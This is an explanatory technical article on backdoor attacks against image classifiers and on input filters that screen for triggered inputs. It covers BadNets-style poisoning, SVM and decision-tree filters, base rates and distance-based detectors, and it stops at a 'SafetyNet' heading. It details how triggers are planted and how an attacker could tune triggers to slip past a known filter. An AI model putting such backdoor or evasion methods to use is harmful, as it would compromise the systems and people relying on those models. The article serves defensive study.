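# Input anomaly filters against backdoored classifiers, and their need for trusted data

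## Backdoored classifiers and where an input filter sits

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so its owner has little reason to suspect it. One family of defences leaves the model unchanged and screens inputs before they reach it. Such an input filter compares each input with examples of legitimate data, meaning the kind of data the owner intends the model to handle, and rejects inputs that do not resemble them. In *Neural Trojans* ("Trojan" is another name for a backdoor), Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) built early filters of this sort from two standard learning methods, support vector machines and decision trees.

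Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of simple units, whose outputs are the network's activations for that input. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network chooses the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to get as many answers right as possible on a large set of labelled examples. No one writes the rule for recognising a stop sign by hand, and it is hard to tell from the weights what other rules they may encode.

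In a targeted misclassification, an attacker chooses which inputs the classifier gets wrong and the wrong label it gives them, called the target label.

The usual example of a backdoor involves a road sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, superimposed a Post-it-sized picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower near the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The trained networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the altered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the picture. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Such an error could cause a self-driving car to go through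 an intersection without stopping.

Gu and colleagues formally describe a trigger as any property, chosen by the attacker, that an input either has or lacks. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a dishonest supplier trains a face-recognition system that controls a door to recognise a spy's face as that of an employee. The trigger here is a whole class of images, rather than a mark such as a sticker added to an ordinary image. A filter may therefore face a legitimate-looking picture with one small patch out of place, or a quite different kind of picture.

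### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A buyer who does not fully trust a model will normally test it on held-out labelled examples and accept it if it is accurate enough. An attacker who expects this test can design the backdoor to pass it. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network, and in some versions slightly below it, while at most 0.09% of triggered digits received a label other than the attacker's target. Clean test images contain no trigger, so accuracy on them does not show how a network responds to one.

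The buyer could test for triggers only by guessing them. As Liu and colleagues point out, the buyer knows what legitimate data look like but knows nothing of the distribution from which the attacker draws the triggers. They add that neural networks are approximate by nature, so a stray error during testing does not prove tampering, and that the buyer usually has no honest copy of the same network to compare with. The street-sign results show how much such a copy might help. Average accuracy on clean signs hardly changed for two of the three triggers (89.3% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest network) and fell to 87.1% for the bomb. But the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, twelve points below the honest network's. That gap might have made a buyer suspicious, but without the honest network's figures, the buyer would probably have concluded that speed-limit signs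 are hard to classify.

### Backdoors, adversarial examples and general poisoning

Backdoor attacks are easily confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Both can involve stickers on a stop sign. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker can choose the pattern freely. The alterations in an adversarial example are specific to the input or the model, and the attacker has to find ones that work. A backdoor attacker can choose any convenient mark, including an inconspicuous one, because training has already taught the model to associate that mark with the target label. However, backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, and they are the only attacks in the literature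 that do, according to the taxonomy maintained by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

General poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, also corrupts the training data, but it aims to make the model worse for everyone. In an early case, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate e-mail, so that a spam filter trained on it would begin to block legitimate messages. Such damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Gu and colleagues note that anyone with a validation set would notice an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the network to misclassify one class 99% of the time.

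The contrast with adversarial examples matters more for an input filter, because it affects what the filter can catch. Liu and colleagues place adversarial examples inside the legitimate distribution and backdoor triggers outside it. If that is right, a detector of unusual inputs should find triggers. Their claim about triggers holds almost by construction for the spy's face, but it is much less obvious for some later triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes one that alters only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see. It still produced the target label in 96.6% of cases after the attacker had altered 4% of the training images.

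### The malicious vendor and the malicious contributor

A defender's options depend on how the attacker got in. In the malicious-vendor threat model, the attacker trains the model and then sells it, supplies it as a paid training service or posts it for download. This attacker controls the training examples, their labels, the training procedure and, if need be, the individual weights. The buyer sees only the finished model, and sometimes can examine its weights and activations but other times can only submit inputs and read the labels that come back. Further training by the buyer does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and only 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger.

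In the malicious-contributor threat model, an honest trainer uses data that an attacker has partly corrupted. Chen and colleagues define this attacker as someone who can manipulate a fraction of the training samples, including their labels, but not the training process or the final model. Their examples are dishonest data curators, crowdsourcing workers and compromised data sources. A weaker attacker supplies samples but does not control the labels, which the trainer assigns. The contamination rate is the share of a dataset that the attacker has inserted or altered. In one face-recognition attack that Guo and colleagues review, the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, and a contamination rate of roughly 0.01% was enough to produce the attacker's target label more than 90% of the time.

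An honest trainer whose contributor supplied poisoned data can search the dataset for suspicious samples before or after using it, but someone who buys a backdoored model from a vendor never sees the training data. Both can still check the model and its inputs, as Guo and colleagues set out. This is a large part of the appeal of input filters, since the same filter can serve both kinds of victim.

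### Filtering inputs, cleaning training data, inspecting models

The filter stands between the outside world and whatever acts on the classifier's answer, such as the door lock or the steering. If an input fails the filter's check, the system rejects it and passes on no label. If the input passes, the classifier's label goes through. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to a firewall. The 2017 filters examine only the image, so they can run before the classifier. *TED++* reads the activations in each layer, so the classifier has to process the input first, and the system withholds the label until the filter has finished.

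The system's designer decides what happens after the filter rejects an input. A door can stay shut until a guard comes, but a car in traffic has no such easy default, so Guo and colleagues ask that a filter in autonomous driving reach a timely and safe decision even when a trigger is present. The filter does not remove the backdoor from the model, so a triggered input that gets past the filter will activate it.

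Cleaning the training data is a different operation, done before the model goes into service. In the method of Chen and colleagues, the trainer first trains a network on the untrusted data, then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and uses them to sort the samples under each label into two clusters. Stop signs with stickers are labeled "speed limit", but the network relies on different features to reach that label than it does for real speed-limit signs, so their activations differ. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples fell into a separate cluster from the legitimate ones. The trainer can then discard or relabel the suspect cluster and repair the model. A buyer without the training set cannot use this method.

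Inspecting the model tests the model as a whole rather than any one input. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to each label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the inspector suspects a backdoor there. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the method as effective against patches but prone to missing triggers that extend over the whole image. An owner who finds a backdoor can reject the model or try to remove the backdoor, e.g. by pruning units or retraining.

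The literature does not always use separate terms for these operations. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) groups the cleaning of training data and the filtering of inputs under "data-level defenses", while Guo and colleagues use "data level" only for inputs at the time of use and give the training dataset its own level. The statistical tools also overlap, since the same outlier test can run on a training set or on a stream of inputs. A good result in one role is not evidence about the other, because a trainer cleaning a dataset has time to compare thousands of samples with one another, while a filter must decide on one input at a time.

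### Three rates

Two numbers describe a filter's performance. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that the filter rejects. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it rejects. In symbols:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

TP and FN are the numbers of triggered inputs that the filter rejects and passes, and FP and TN are the numbers of legitimate inputs that it rejects and passes. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate. Most filters score each input and reject those that score above a threshold, so a stricter threshold raises both rates.

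The false positive rate is especially important because triggered inputs are likely to be rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, ten of them triggered, and its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter will reject about nine triggered inputs and 500 legitimate ones. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and someone has to handle the legitimate inputs that were rejected.

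The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images already in the target class, since these would get that label with or without a trigger. With a filter in place, a triggered input must both pass the filter and fool the classifier. If the attack success rate is 95% without a filter and the filter rejects 90% of triggered inputs, between 5% and 10% of triggered inputs still succeed. The exact figure depends on how many of the inputs that pass the filter also activate the backdoor, which can't be calculated from the two separate rates.

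### What makes a dataset trusted

A filter that rejects inputs unlike legitimate data needs a sample of legitimate data to start from. A trusted dataset is a sample that the defender has reason to believe is clean, where that reason doesn't depend on the attacker. Cleanness is the first requirement because if the sample contains triggered examples, the filter's model of normal inputs will include them.

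The data must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. A clean collection of Swedish road signs would be a poor guide to what is normal on an American road, and a filter that relied on it would probably reject many harmless signs. The sample must be large enough to show the ordinary variety of each class, and the size required varies widely. Chen and colleagues put the trusted data behind the 2017 defences at 10,000 to 60,000 samples for handwritten digits, whereas Le and colleagues assume as few as two per class and report strong results with five.

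Some methods also need correct labels. The 2017 filter needs them because it trains a separate detector for each class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement, since a defender may have bought the classifier because nobody had labelled the data.

Researchers commonly assume that the defender has a trusted dataset. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, call a clean and trusted holdout set "a standard assumption in the literature" and adopt it for every threat model they consider. But Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list limited access to trusted clean data first among the practical constraints on a defender. A trainer who relies on crowdsourced data may have only the source that the attacker has contaminated, and a buyer may have only the data that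 the vendor supplied.

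## One classifier per class: the SVM and decision-tree filter

Liu and colleagues assume that the buyer has trusted data. The buyer is supposed to know the network's original training and test data, or at least the distribution behind them, and to lack only examples of the trigger. The buyer therefore can't use the obvious design, a classifier trained to separate triggered inputs from legitimate ones, because training it would require samples of both.

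They avoid the problem by using the class labels. A one-vs-rest classifier separates one class from all the others. For handwritten digits, the buyer trains ten of them, one for each digit. A legitimate input must be one of the ten digits, so at least one classifier should accept it. If none does, the filter rejects the input as an anomaly.

Support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and the rule itself all existed before 2017. Under the rule, a set of one-vs-rest classifiers labels a sample "unknown" when all of them return a negative answer. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a standard option in open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that may be given samples from classes absent from their training data. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to backdoors, and later work has moved beyond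 their version. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) builds the per-class decisions into the output layer of a deep network. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) treats trigger detection as a separate category, which includes methods that monitor the backdoored model's output probabilities as well as the input.

### The rejection rule

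For a task with K classes, the defender trains the filter once and then uses it to screen each input.

Training:

1. Take a trusted dataset in which every sample has a class label from 1 to K.
2. For each class k, mark the samples of class k as positive and all the other samples as negative.
3. Train a two-way classifier on the samples marked in this way. Call it g_k.

Screening an input x:

1. Run all K classifiers on x.
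2. If at least one of them returns "positive", pass x to the network.
3. If all of them return "negative", reject x.

None of these steps uses the network, so the buyer can use the filter with a network whose weights the vendor has locked, and can keep the same filter after switching to another vendor's network for the same task. However, the filter also doesn't check the label that the network gives. If a triggered image looks enough like a 4 for the "4" classifier to accept it, the filter passes the image even if the network then labels it "7".

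A buyer could tighten the rule by accepting an image that the network labels "7" only if the "7" classifier also accepts it. This would catch more triggered inputs but reject more legitimate ones. It would also make the filter nearly a second digit classifier, which a buyer with 60,000 labelled images could have trained from the start.

### The experiment with printed 4s

The legitimate data came from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 255. According to *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges), about 250 people, some Census Bureau employees and others high-school students, wrote the training digits, and a separate group wrote the test digits.

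For triggers, Liu and colleagues took images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. A printed 4 somewhat resembles a handwritten one but comes from a different distribution. They trained ten backdoored networks, each with one hidden layer of 300 units, on the 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s. The first network learned to label printed 4s "0", the second "1", and so on up to "9". In testing, 152 printed 4s received the target label 99.2% of the time, averaged over the ten networks. Average accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a clean network. (One of the ten networks is an odd case, since its target label was "4", which is the right answer for a printed 4.)

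The researchers then trained ten SVMs and ten decision trees on the 60,000 handwritten digits and no printed ones, and tested each set as a filter on 10,000 handwritten digits and 1,016 printed 4s. Since 1,016 is the sum of 864 and 152, the test probably included the printed 4s used to train the networks. That would not have inflated the filters' results, because the filters were not trained on any printed 4s.

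The SVM filter detected 72.6% of the 1,016 printed 4s and missed about 278. The decision-tree filter detected 99.8% and missed about two. Their false positive rates on the 10,000 handwritten digits were 13.4% and 12.2%, so each wrongly rejected more than 1,200.

The network could classify most of those rejected digits correctly. An average backdoored network misclassified about 223 of the 10,000 test digits, while the tree filter rejected about 1,220, so even if the filter rejected every misclassified digit, roughly 1,000 of its rejections were digits that the network classified correctly. The filter treats an input as anomalous whenever its own classifiers fail to recognize it, and a decision tree is much worse at recognizing digits than a neural network is. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) ran many standard methods on MNIST for comparison with *Fashion-MNIST*, their dataset of clothing pictures,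 and no single tree exceeded 88.6% accuracy. A digit fails the filter only if the tree for its own class rejects it, so the filter's trees must have rejected at least 12.2% of the digits that they had been trained to accept.

### Retraining and the autoencoder

Liu and colleagues tested two other defences on the same networks. One, retraining, continues to train the purchased network on legitimate data alone, in the hope that the new updates overwrite the backdoor. They used up to 12,000 labelled digits, a fifth of the original training set. The attack success rate fell below 10% with more than 10,000 digits and reached 5.9% with 12,000.

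The third defence alters each input with an autoencoder before the network receives it. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Training minimises the average squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. Since the autoencoder trains only on legitimate digits, it should reconstruct other handwritten digits well and distort anything else. The printed 4s came out so distorted that a human observer could not identify some of them.

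| Defence | Result on printed 4s | Cost on handwritten digits | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM filter | Rejects 72.6% | Rejects 13.4% | Labelled legitimate data |
| Decision-tree filter | Rejects 99.8% | Rejects 12.2% | Labelled legitimate data |
| Retraining | 5.9% still receive the target label | Accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points | Labelled legitimate data and the ability to change the network's weights |
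| Autoencoder | 9.8% still receive the target label | Accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points | Legitimate data without labels |

The autoencoder did better than 9.8% suggests, because that is about what one would expect if it had disabled the backdoors completely. If the backdoors had no effect and all ten networks gave any printed 4 the same label, that label would be the target label of exactly one network, and the average attack success rate would be 10%. With the autoencoder in place, the backdoored networks gave printed 4s the same label as the clean network in 96.8% of cases, which is further evidence of this. Retraining brought the average to 5.9%, which is below 10%, so the retrained networks must still have disagreed with one another about some of the printed 4s.

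After retraining or with an autoencoder, the system misreads a few more legitimate digits than before, without anyone knowing which ones. A filter rejects many more, but each rejection is visible, so the designer can arrange for someone to deal with it. A filter that catches a triggered input also gives it no label, whereas the other two defences still let the network label it. With either of those, in the door lock example, a spy whose face no longer matched the intended employee might still match a different one.

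Liu and colleagues recommend the tree filter when a triggered backdoor could be very damaging and a moderate false positive rate is acceptable.

### How many rejections are correct

Whether 12.2% counts as moderate depends on how often triggered inputs arrive. Let p be the share of inputs that are triggered, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

share of rejections that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

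The tree filter rejects 99.8% of triggered inputs and 12.2% of legitimate ones. If one input in 1,000 is triggered, it will on average reject about 122 legitimate inputs for every triggered one, so only about 0.8% of its rejections are correct. For the SVM filter, the share is about 0.5%.

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the trees detected every printed 4, the share of rejections that are correct would still be 0.8%. For half of the rejections to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, less than a hundredth of the trees' actual rate.

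This problem was well known in computer security long before anyone studied backdoors in neural networks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from real attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits such systems, and he expected repeated false alarms to soon teach a security officer to ignore all alarms. An input filter can block an input without waiting for anyone to respond, but if the staff who handle rejected inputs get used to approving them, they will approve the triggered ones too.

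If one input in 1,000 is triggered, an input that passes the tree filter has about a 1 in 440,000 chance of being triggered, and one that passes the SVM filter has about a 1 in 3,200 chance. A tree filter with these error rates could therefore suit a system that can easily ask for another sample, such as a second photograph at a door, provided that legitimate users are likely to pass on the second attempt. Someone whose handwritten digit the trees reject because the handwriting is unusual may well fail again.

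### Half-spaces and boxes

An input filter should accept only the region of possible inputs that the legitimate data occupy. SVMs and decision trees are instead trained to find a boundary between positive and negative examples, and in this filter the negative examples are the other nine digits. The possible inputs are unlimited, but the classifier learns to exclude only the few negative classes in its training data, a weakness that *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) describes as a negative set bias.

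In a linear SVM, the boundary is flat. The classifier multiplies the value of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With x for the pixel values, w for the weights and b for the constant, it accepts the image if

w·x + b > 0

The images for which the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space with 784 dimensions. Training places the hyperplane to leave the widest possible gap between it and the nearest examples on either side, with some allowance for examples that it cannot separate. Everything on the positive side counts as a member of the class. This region is a half-space, which extends away from the hyperplane without limit.

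Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in *Toward Open Set Recognition* with an SVM trained to distinguish dogs from frogs and birds. If a picture of a raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the hyperplane, the SVM classifies it as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data. They define open space risk as the share of the accepted region away from the training examples, and reduce it by adding a second hyperplane parallel to the first, which confines the class to the slab between them. But as *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out, the slab still extends without limit in every direction parallel to its faces.

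Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so the part of the half-space that images can occupy is bounded, but these bounds help the filter little. The image with the highest possible score for the digit 4 has every pixel with a positive weight set to 255 and every other pixel set to 0. It would score higher than any real 4, and it need not look like a digit.

A decision tree classifies an image by testing one pixel at a time. The first test might be whether the pixel in row 14, column 10 is brighter than 127. The result determines which of two tests comes next, and so on until the tree labels the image positive or negative. Images that follow the same path through the tree have the same results on the same tests, so they lie in a box whose sides are pixel thresholds. The tree accepts the images in boxes labeled positive.

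A box has sides only where the tree has made a test. A route with ten tests constrains at most ten of the 784 pixels and leaves at least 774 free to take any value, so we can't conclude that the trees did so well because their boxes fit tightly around the digits. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng et al., 2024) notes that the regions a forest learns can be unbounded, and that an unmodified forest cannot identify samples from new classes. A tree's boxes together cover the whole input space, so an image unlike anything in the training data still lands in one of them, and nothing in the training procedure ensures that this box is a negative one.

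### Why the trees may have done better

Liu and colleagues do not explain why the trees caught 27 percentage points more of the printed 4s than the SVMs did, or state which kernel the SVMs used. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a suitable one lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. Any explanation for the gap is therefore a hypothesis.

The half-space account applies only if the SVMs were linear, and their false positive rate is weak evidence that they were. In the tests of Xiao and colleagues, linear SVMs reached at most 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, while SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, a common choice for curved boundaries, reached 97.3%. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of only 1.4% for a Gaussian-kernel SVM. It would be surprising if classifiers that accurate had rejected 13.4% of ordinary digits. The evidence is weak because ordinary accuracy depends on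 which class has the highest score, while the filter requires some score to be above zero, so a badly tuned Gaussian kernel could easily reject many legitimate digits. If the kernel was Gaussian, each SVM may have accepted only a bounded region, which Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove happens exactly when the constant b is negative.

If the SVMs were linear, one possible explanation is that the two methods combine evidence differently. A linear SVM adds up contributions from all the pixels, so a strong match in one part of the image can make up for a mismatch elsewhere. A printed 4 with thick black strokes could score highly on the pixels it shares with handwritten 4s, even if other strokes were out of place. In a decision tree, an image must pass every test on the route to a given positive box, so a strong match on one test can't make up for failing another.

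Each classifier was trained on about nine negative digits for every positive one, and this imbalance may also have helped. Mendes Júnior and colleagues observed that one-vs-rest SVMs with a Gaussian kernel usually accept only a bounded region, and suggested informally that this happens because the negative examples outnumber the positive ones and tend to surround them. Something similar could be true of trees. If most of a tree's boxes are negative, an image that fails the expected tests is more likely to end up in a negative box. The imbalance alone would not explain the gap, since the SVMs were trained on the same data.

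The filter may instead have detected a difference in how the printed and handwritten digits were prepared, which an attacker could remove in a few minutes. The makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, then centred it by its centre of mass in a 28-by-28 grid. Small differences in position matter to classifiers that read raw pixels, and LeCun and colleagues note that SVMs make fewer errors if the digits are centred by their outer edges instead. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they scaled or positioned the printed 4s. If the 4s were slightly larger than the handwritten digits, or sat a few pixels to one side, their strokes would have missed many of the pixels that the trees test.

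The near-perfect result makes this possibility worth taking seriously. The "4" tree had to accept most handwritten 4s, which vary greatly between writers, yet it rejected almost every printed 4 in every font. Some difference between the two groups must have been very consistent. To help identify it, an experimenter could prepare the printed 4s in exactly the same way as MNIST, add printed versions of the other nine digits, and run the filter again. This would not require a backdoored network, because the filter does not use one.

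### What happens with more classes

Ten classes is a small number. A triggered input gets past the filter if any one of the classifiers accepts it, so each additional class gives it another chance. Suppose that each of the K classifiers wrongly accepts a share a of triggered inputs, and that their errors are independent. One classifier rejects a triggered input with probability 1 − a. The filter rejects it only if all K classifiers do, so

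detection rate = (1 − a)^K

The tree filter detected 99.8% of triggered inputs with K = 10, which implies an a of about 0.02%. With the same a, it would detect 98% with 100 classes and about 82% with 1,000, a common number for image-recognition tasks. The SVM filter's 72.6% detection rate implies an a of about 3.2%, so with 100 classes it would detect only 4% of triggered inputs.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The ten classifiers learned from the same 60,000 images, with only the positive and negative labels changed, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. They are also unlikely to all accept the same share of triggers. A printed 4 resembles a 4 much more than it resembles a 0, and the "4" tree may have accepted both of the images that got through. In that case, adding hundreds of classes that look nothing like a 4 would barely weaken the filter.

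The detection rate can be bounded without assuming independence. It is lowest if no two classifiers ever accept the same triggered input, at 1 − K·a, or 80% for 1,000 classes, and highest if they all accept exactly the same ones, at 1 − a, or 99.98%. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case for that value of a, and more overlap between the classifiers' errors would raise it.

The value of a is very uncertain because it rests on about two missed images out of 1,016. A 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.7%, and at 1,000 classes the formula gives detection rates between 98% and 49% over that range. The interval may be too narrow, because it treats the printed 4s as independent samples although many fonts look alike. The value of a would probably also change with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, each classifier would train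 on 999 negative examples for every positive one, which might lead it to accept fewer triggered inputs and fewer legitimate inputs of its own class.

### One kind of trigger

All of these figures come from a single kind of trigger. Scheirer and colleagues offer a way to express how narrow such a test is. They define the openness of a recognition problem as

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

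where the target classes are the ones that the system has to recognise. It is 0% when the test contains only classes known from training, and approaches 100% as the number of unknown classes grows. The 2017 experiment had ten training classes, ten target classes and eleven testing classes, namely the ten digits and the printed 4s. Its openness was about 2.4%. With 100 kinds of unfamiliar input instead of one, it would have been 59%.

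The printed 4s also replaced the whole handwritten image, so a classifier that uses any substantial part of the image has a chance of detecting the change. Many backdoors leave most of the image unchanged, as the yellow Post-it on the stop sign did.

The 2017 filters would very likely offer no protection against the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues placed in the corner of MNIST digits. Because the digits have a margin around them, a corner pixel is very likely blank in all 60,000 training images. A decision tree tests only pixels that help separate the training examples, so it would never test one that has the same value in all of them. In a standard linear SVM, the weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so a pixel that is always zero receives a weight of zero. Both filters would therefore give a digit the same result with or without the trigger, and their detection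 rate would equal their false positive rate, about 12% for the trees and 13% for the SVMs.

An attacker could also exploit this weakness with a less extreme trigger. Liu and colleagues assume that the vendor has access to the same legitimate data as the buyer. A vendor who expected this defence could therefore train a similar filter, test candidate triggers on it and build the backdoor around those that passed. In the 2017 test, more than a quarter of the printed 4s passed the SVM filter. A vendor who had used only the fonts of those 4s might have evaded the filter almost completely, knowing only its method and training data.

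## Filters that measure distance from legitimate data

The one-vs-rest filter accepts any input on the correct side of a boundary between classes, even one far from every training example. Other detectors score an input by how close it is to known legitimate data and reject it if the score is too low. General-purpose detectors of this kind predate research on backdoors in neural networks. Security researchers later applied them to the activations inside a network, first to catch adversarial examples and then to catch triggers.

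### The one-class SVM and the RBF kernel

A one-class SVM, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published in 2001, learns from legitimate examples alone and needs no class labels. Given n training examples x₁ to xₙ, training chooses weights w, an offset ρ and a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each example so as to minimise

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn))·Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ for every i

The kernel maps an input x to Φ(x) in another space, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one among the original images. The filter accepts a new input x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. The first and last terms of the objective push the boundary away from the origin of that space and towards the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the boundary, so the middle term penalizes leaving examples outside.

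The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. At most a fraction ν of the training examples fall outside the boundary, and at least a fraction ν become support vectors, which the finished detector keeps to compare with new inputs. With ν = 0.05 and 60,000 training digits, at most 3,000 fall outside. A defender can therefore choose an approximate false positive rate in advance, although new legitimate inputs tend to fall outside somewhat more often than the training examples.

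The usual kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), another name for the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs and σ is the kernel's width. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one width apart, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three. An input's score is a weighted sum of its kernel values with all the support vectors. In a one-class SVM all the weights are positive, so an input far from every support vector scores close to zero, and the filter rejects it whichever direction it lies in.

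The width σ has to suit the data. If σ is much smaller than the usual distance between legitimate examples, the filter rejects almost every new input. If σ is much larger, all inputs get about the same score, and the filter can't separate strange inputs from ordinary ones.

### Isolation forests

The best-known tree-based counterpart is the isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008. Like the one-class SVM, and unlike the decision trees in the 2017 filter, it needs no labels. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of legitimate data, typically 256 examples. It picks a random feature (for an image, one pixel) and a random cut-off between that feature's smallest and largest values in the sample, then splits the sample in two at the cut-off. It splits each part in the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

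An unusual input tends to end up alone after only a few splits, because there is little data near it. The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits that it takes to isolate x, over all the trees, and c is the number that one would expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 examples. An input that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only four scores 0.76. A high score here means an anomaly, so the filter rejects inputs above its threshold.

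The isolation forest does not measure distance directly. All its cut-offs lie between the smallest and largest values in the sample, so an input far outside that range gets the same score as one just beyond it. The forest also cannot split on a pixel that is blank in every training example. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger would therefore have no effect on an isolation forest trained on MNIST, or on the 2017 decision trees. It would change the value of an RBF kernel, but only slightly.

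### Why distance in pixels misses a small trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a white 3-by-3 patch to the blank margin of an MNIST digit, changing 9 of the 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the nine changes by at most 1, so the patch moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most √9 = 3.

Two handwritten 4s might be identical except that one has its upright stroke, about 20 pixels tall, one pixel further to the right. In each of the 20 rows, one pixel changes from ink to blank and another from blank to ink, so 40 pixels change and the distance is √40, or about 6.3. Real strokes have grey edges, which might halve the squared distance, but the distance would still be about 4.5. Two 4s by different people usually differ by much more than one slightly displaced stroke.

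All the training images are blank where the patch goes, so the patch adds 9 to an input's squared distance from every one of them and multiplies every kernel value in an RBF score by exp(−9/(2σ²)). With a kernel width of σ = 5, that factor is 0.84. A digit at a distance of 6.0 from a support vector would then have the same kernel value with the patch as a digit at a distance of 6.7 has without it. A threshold strict enough to catch the patch would also reject many legitimate digits with slightly unusual handwriting. A narrower kernel would not help much, since it magnifies the effect of handwriting differences along with that of the patch.

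The printed 4s in the 2017 experiment replaced the whole image, so pixel distance might work better on them. To detect stickers, single pixels and faint patterns, the filter needs a distance measure that the trigger increases more than ordinary variation does.

### Measuring activations instead

The backdoored network's activations may provide a useful measure of distance. For a small patch to override the rest of the image, some of the network's units must respond to it strongly enough to change the label, so a small change in pixels can cause a large change in activations.

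Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how much ten attacks change an image's pixels and the network's activations. On one of their datasets, CIFAR-10 (a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes), a patch in the style of Gu and colleagues moved the images by an average distance of 2.8. BppAttack, which makes the colours of the whole image slightly coarser, moved them by only 0.5, and an attack that blends a faint picture into the image moved them by 4.9. The researchers also calculated how far apart clean and triggered images were in the network's last hidden layer, along the directions that best separate them. The results were 2.0 for the patch, 1.9 for BppAttack and 2.1 for the blended picture. BppAttack therefore changed the activations almost as much as the blended picture did, although it changed the pixels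 far less.

Some measures of activations show a trigger more clearly than others. Tajalli and colleagues also calculated how clearly the poisoned training images formed a separate cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. The patch scored 0.51. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct, scored about zero at a contamination rate of 0.3%, although its attack success rate was 98.9%. On the first measure, which uses triggered images like those a filter would receive, Narcissus scored 1.9, close to the patch. These scores measure separation between groups, not detection rates, but they suggest that a filter's success depends on which aspect of the activations it uses.

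### SafetyNet

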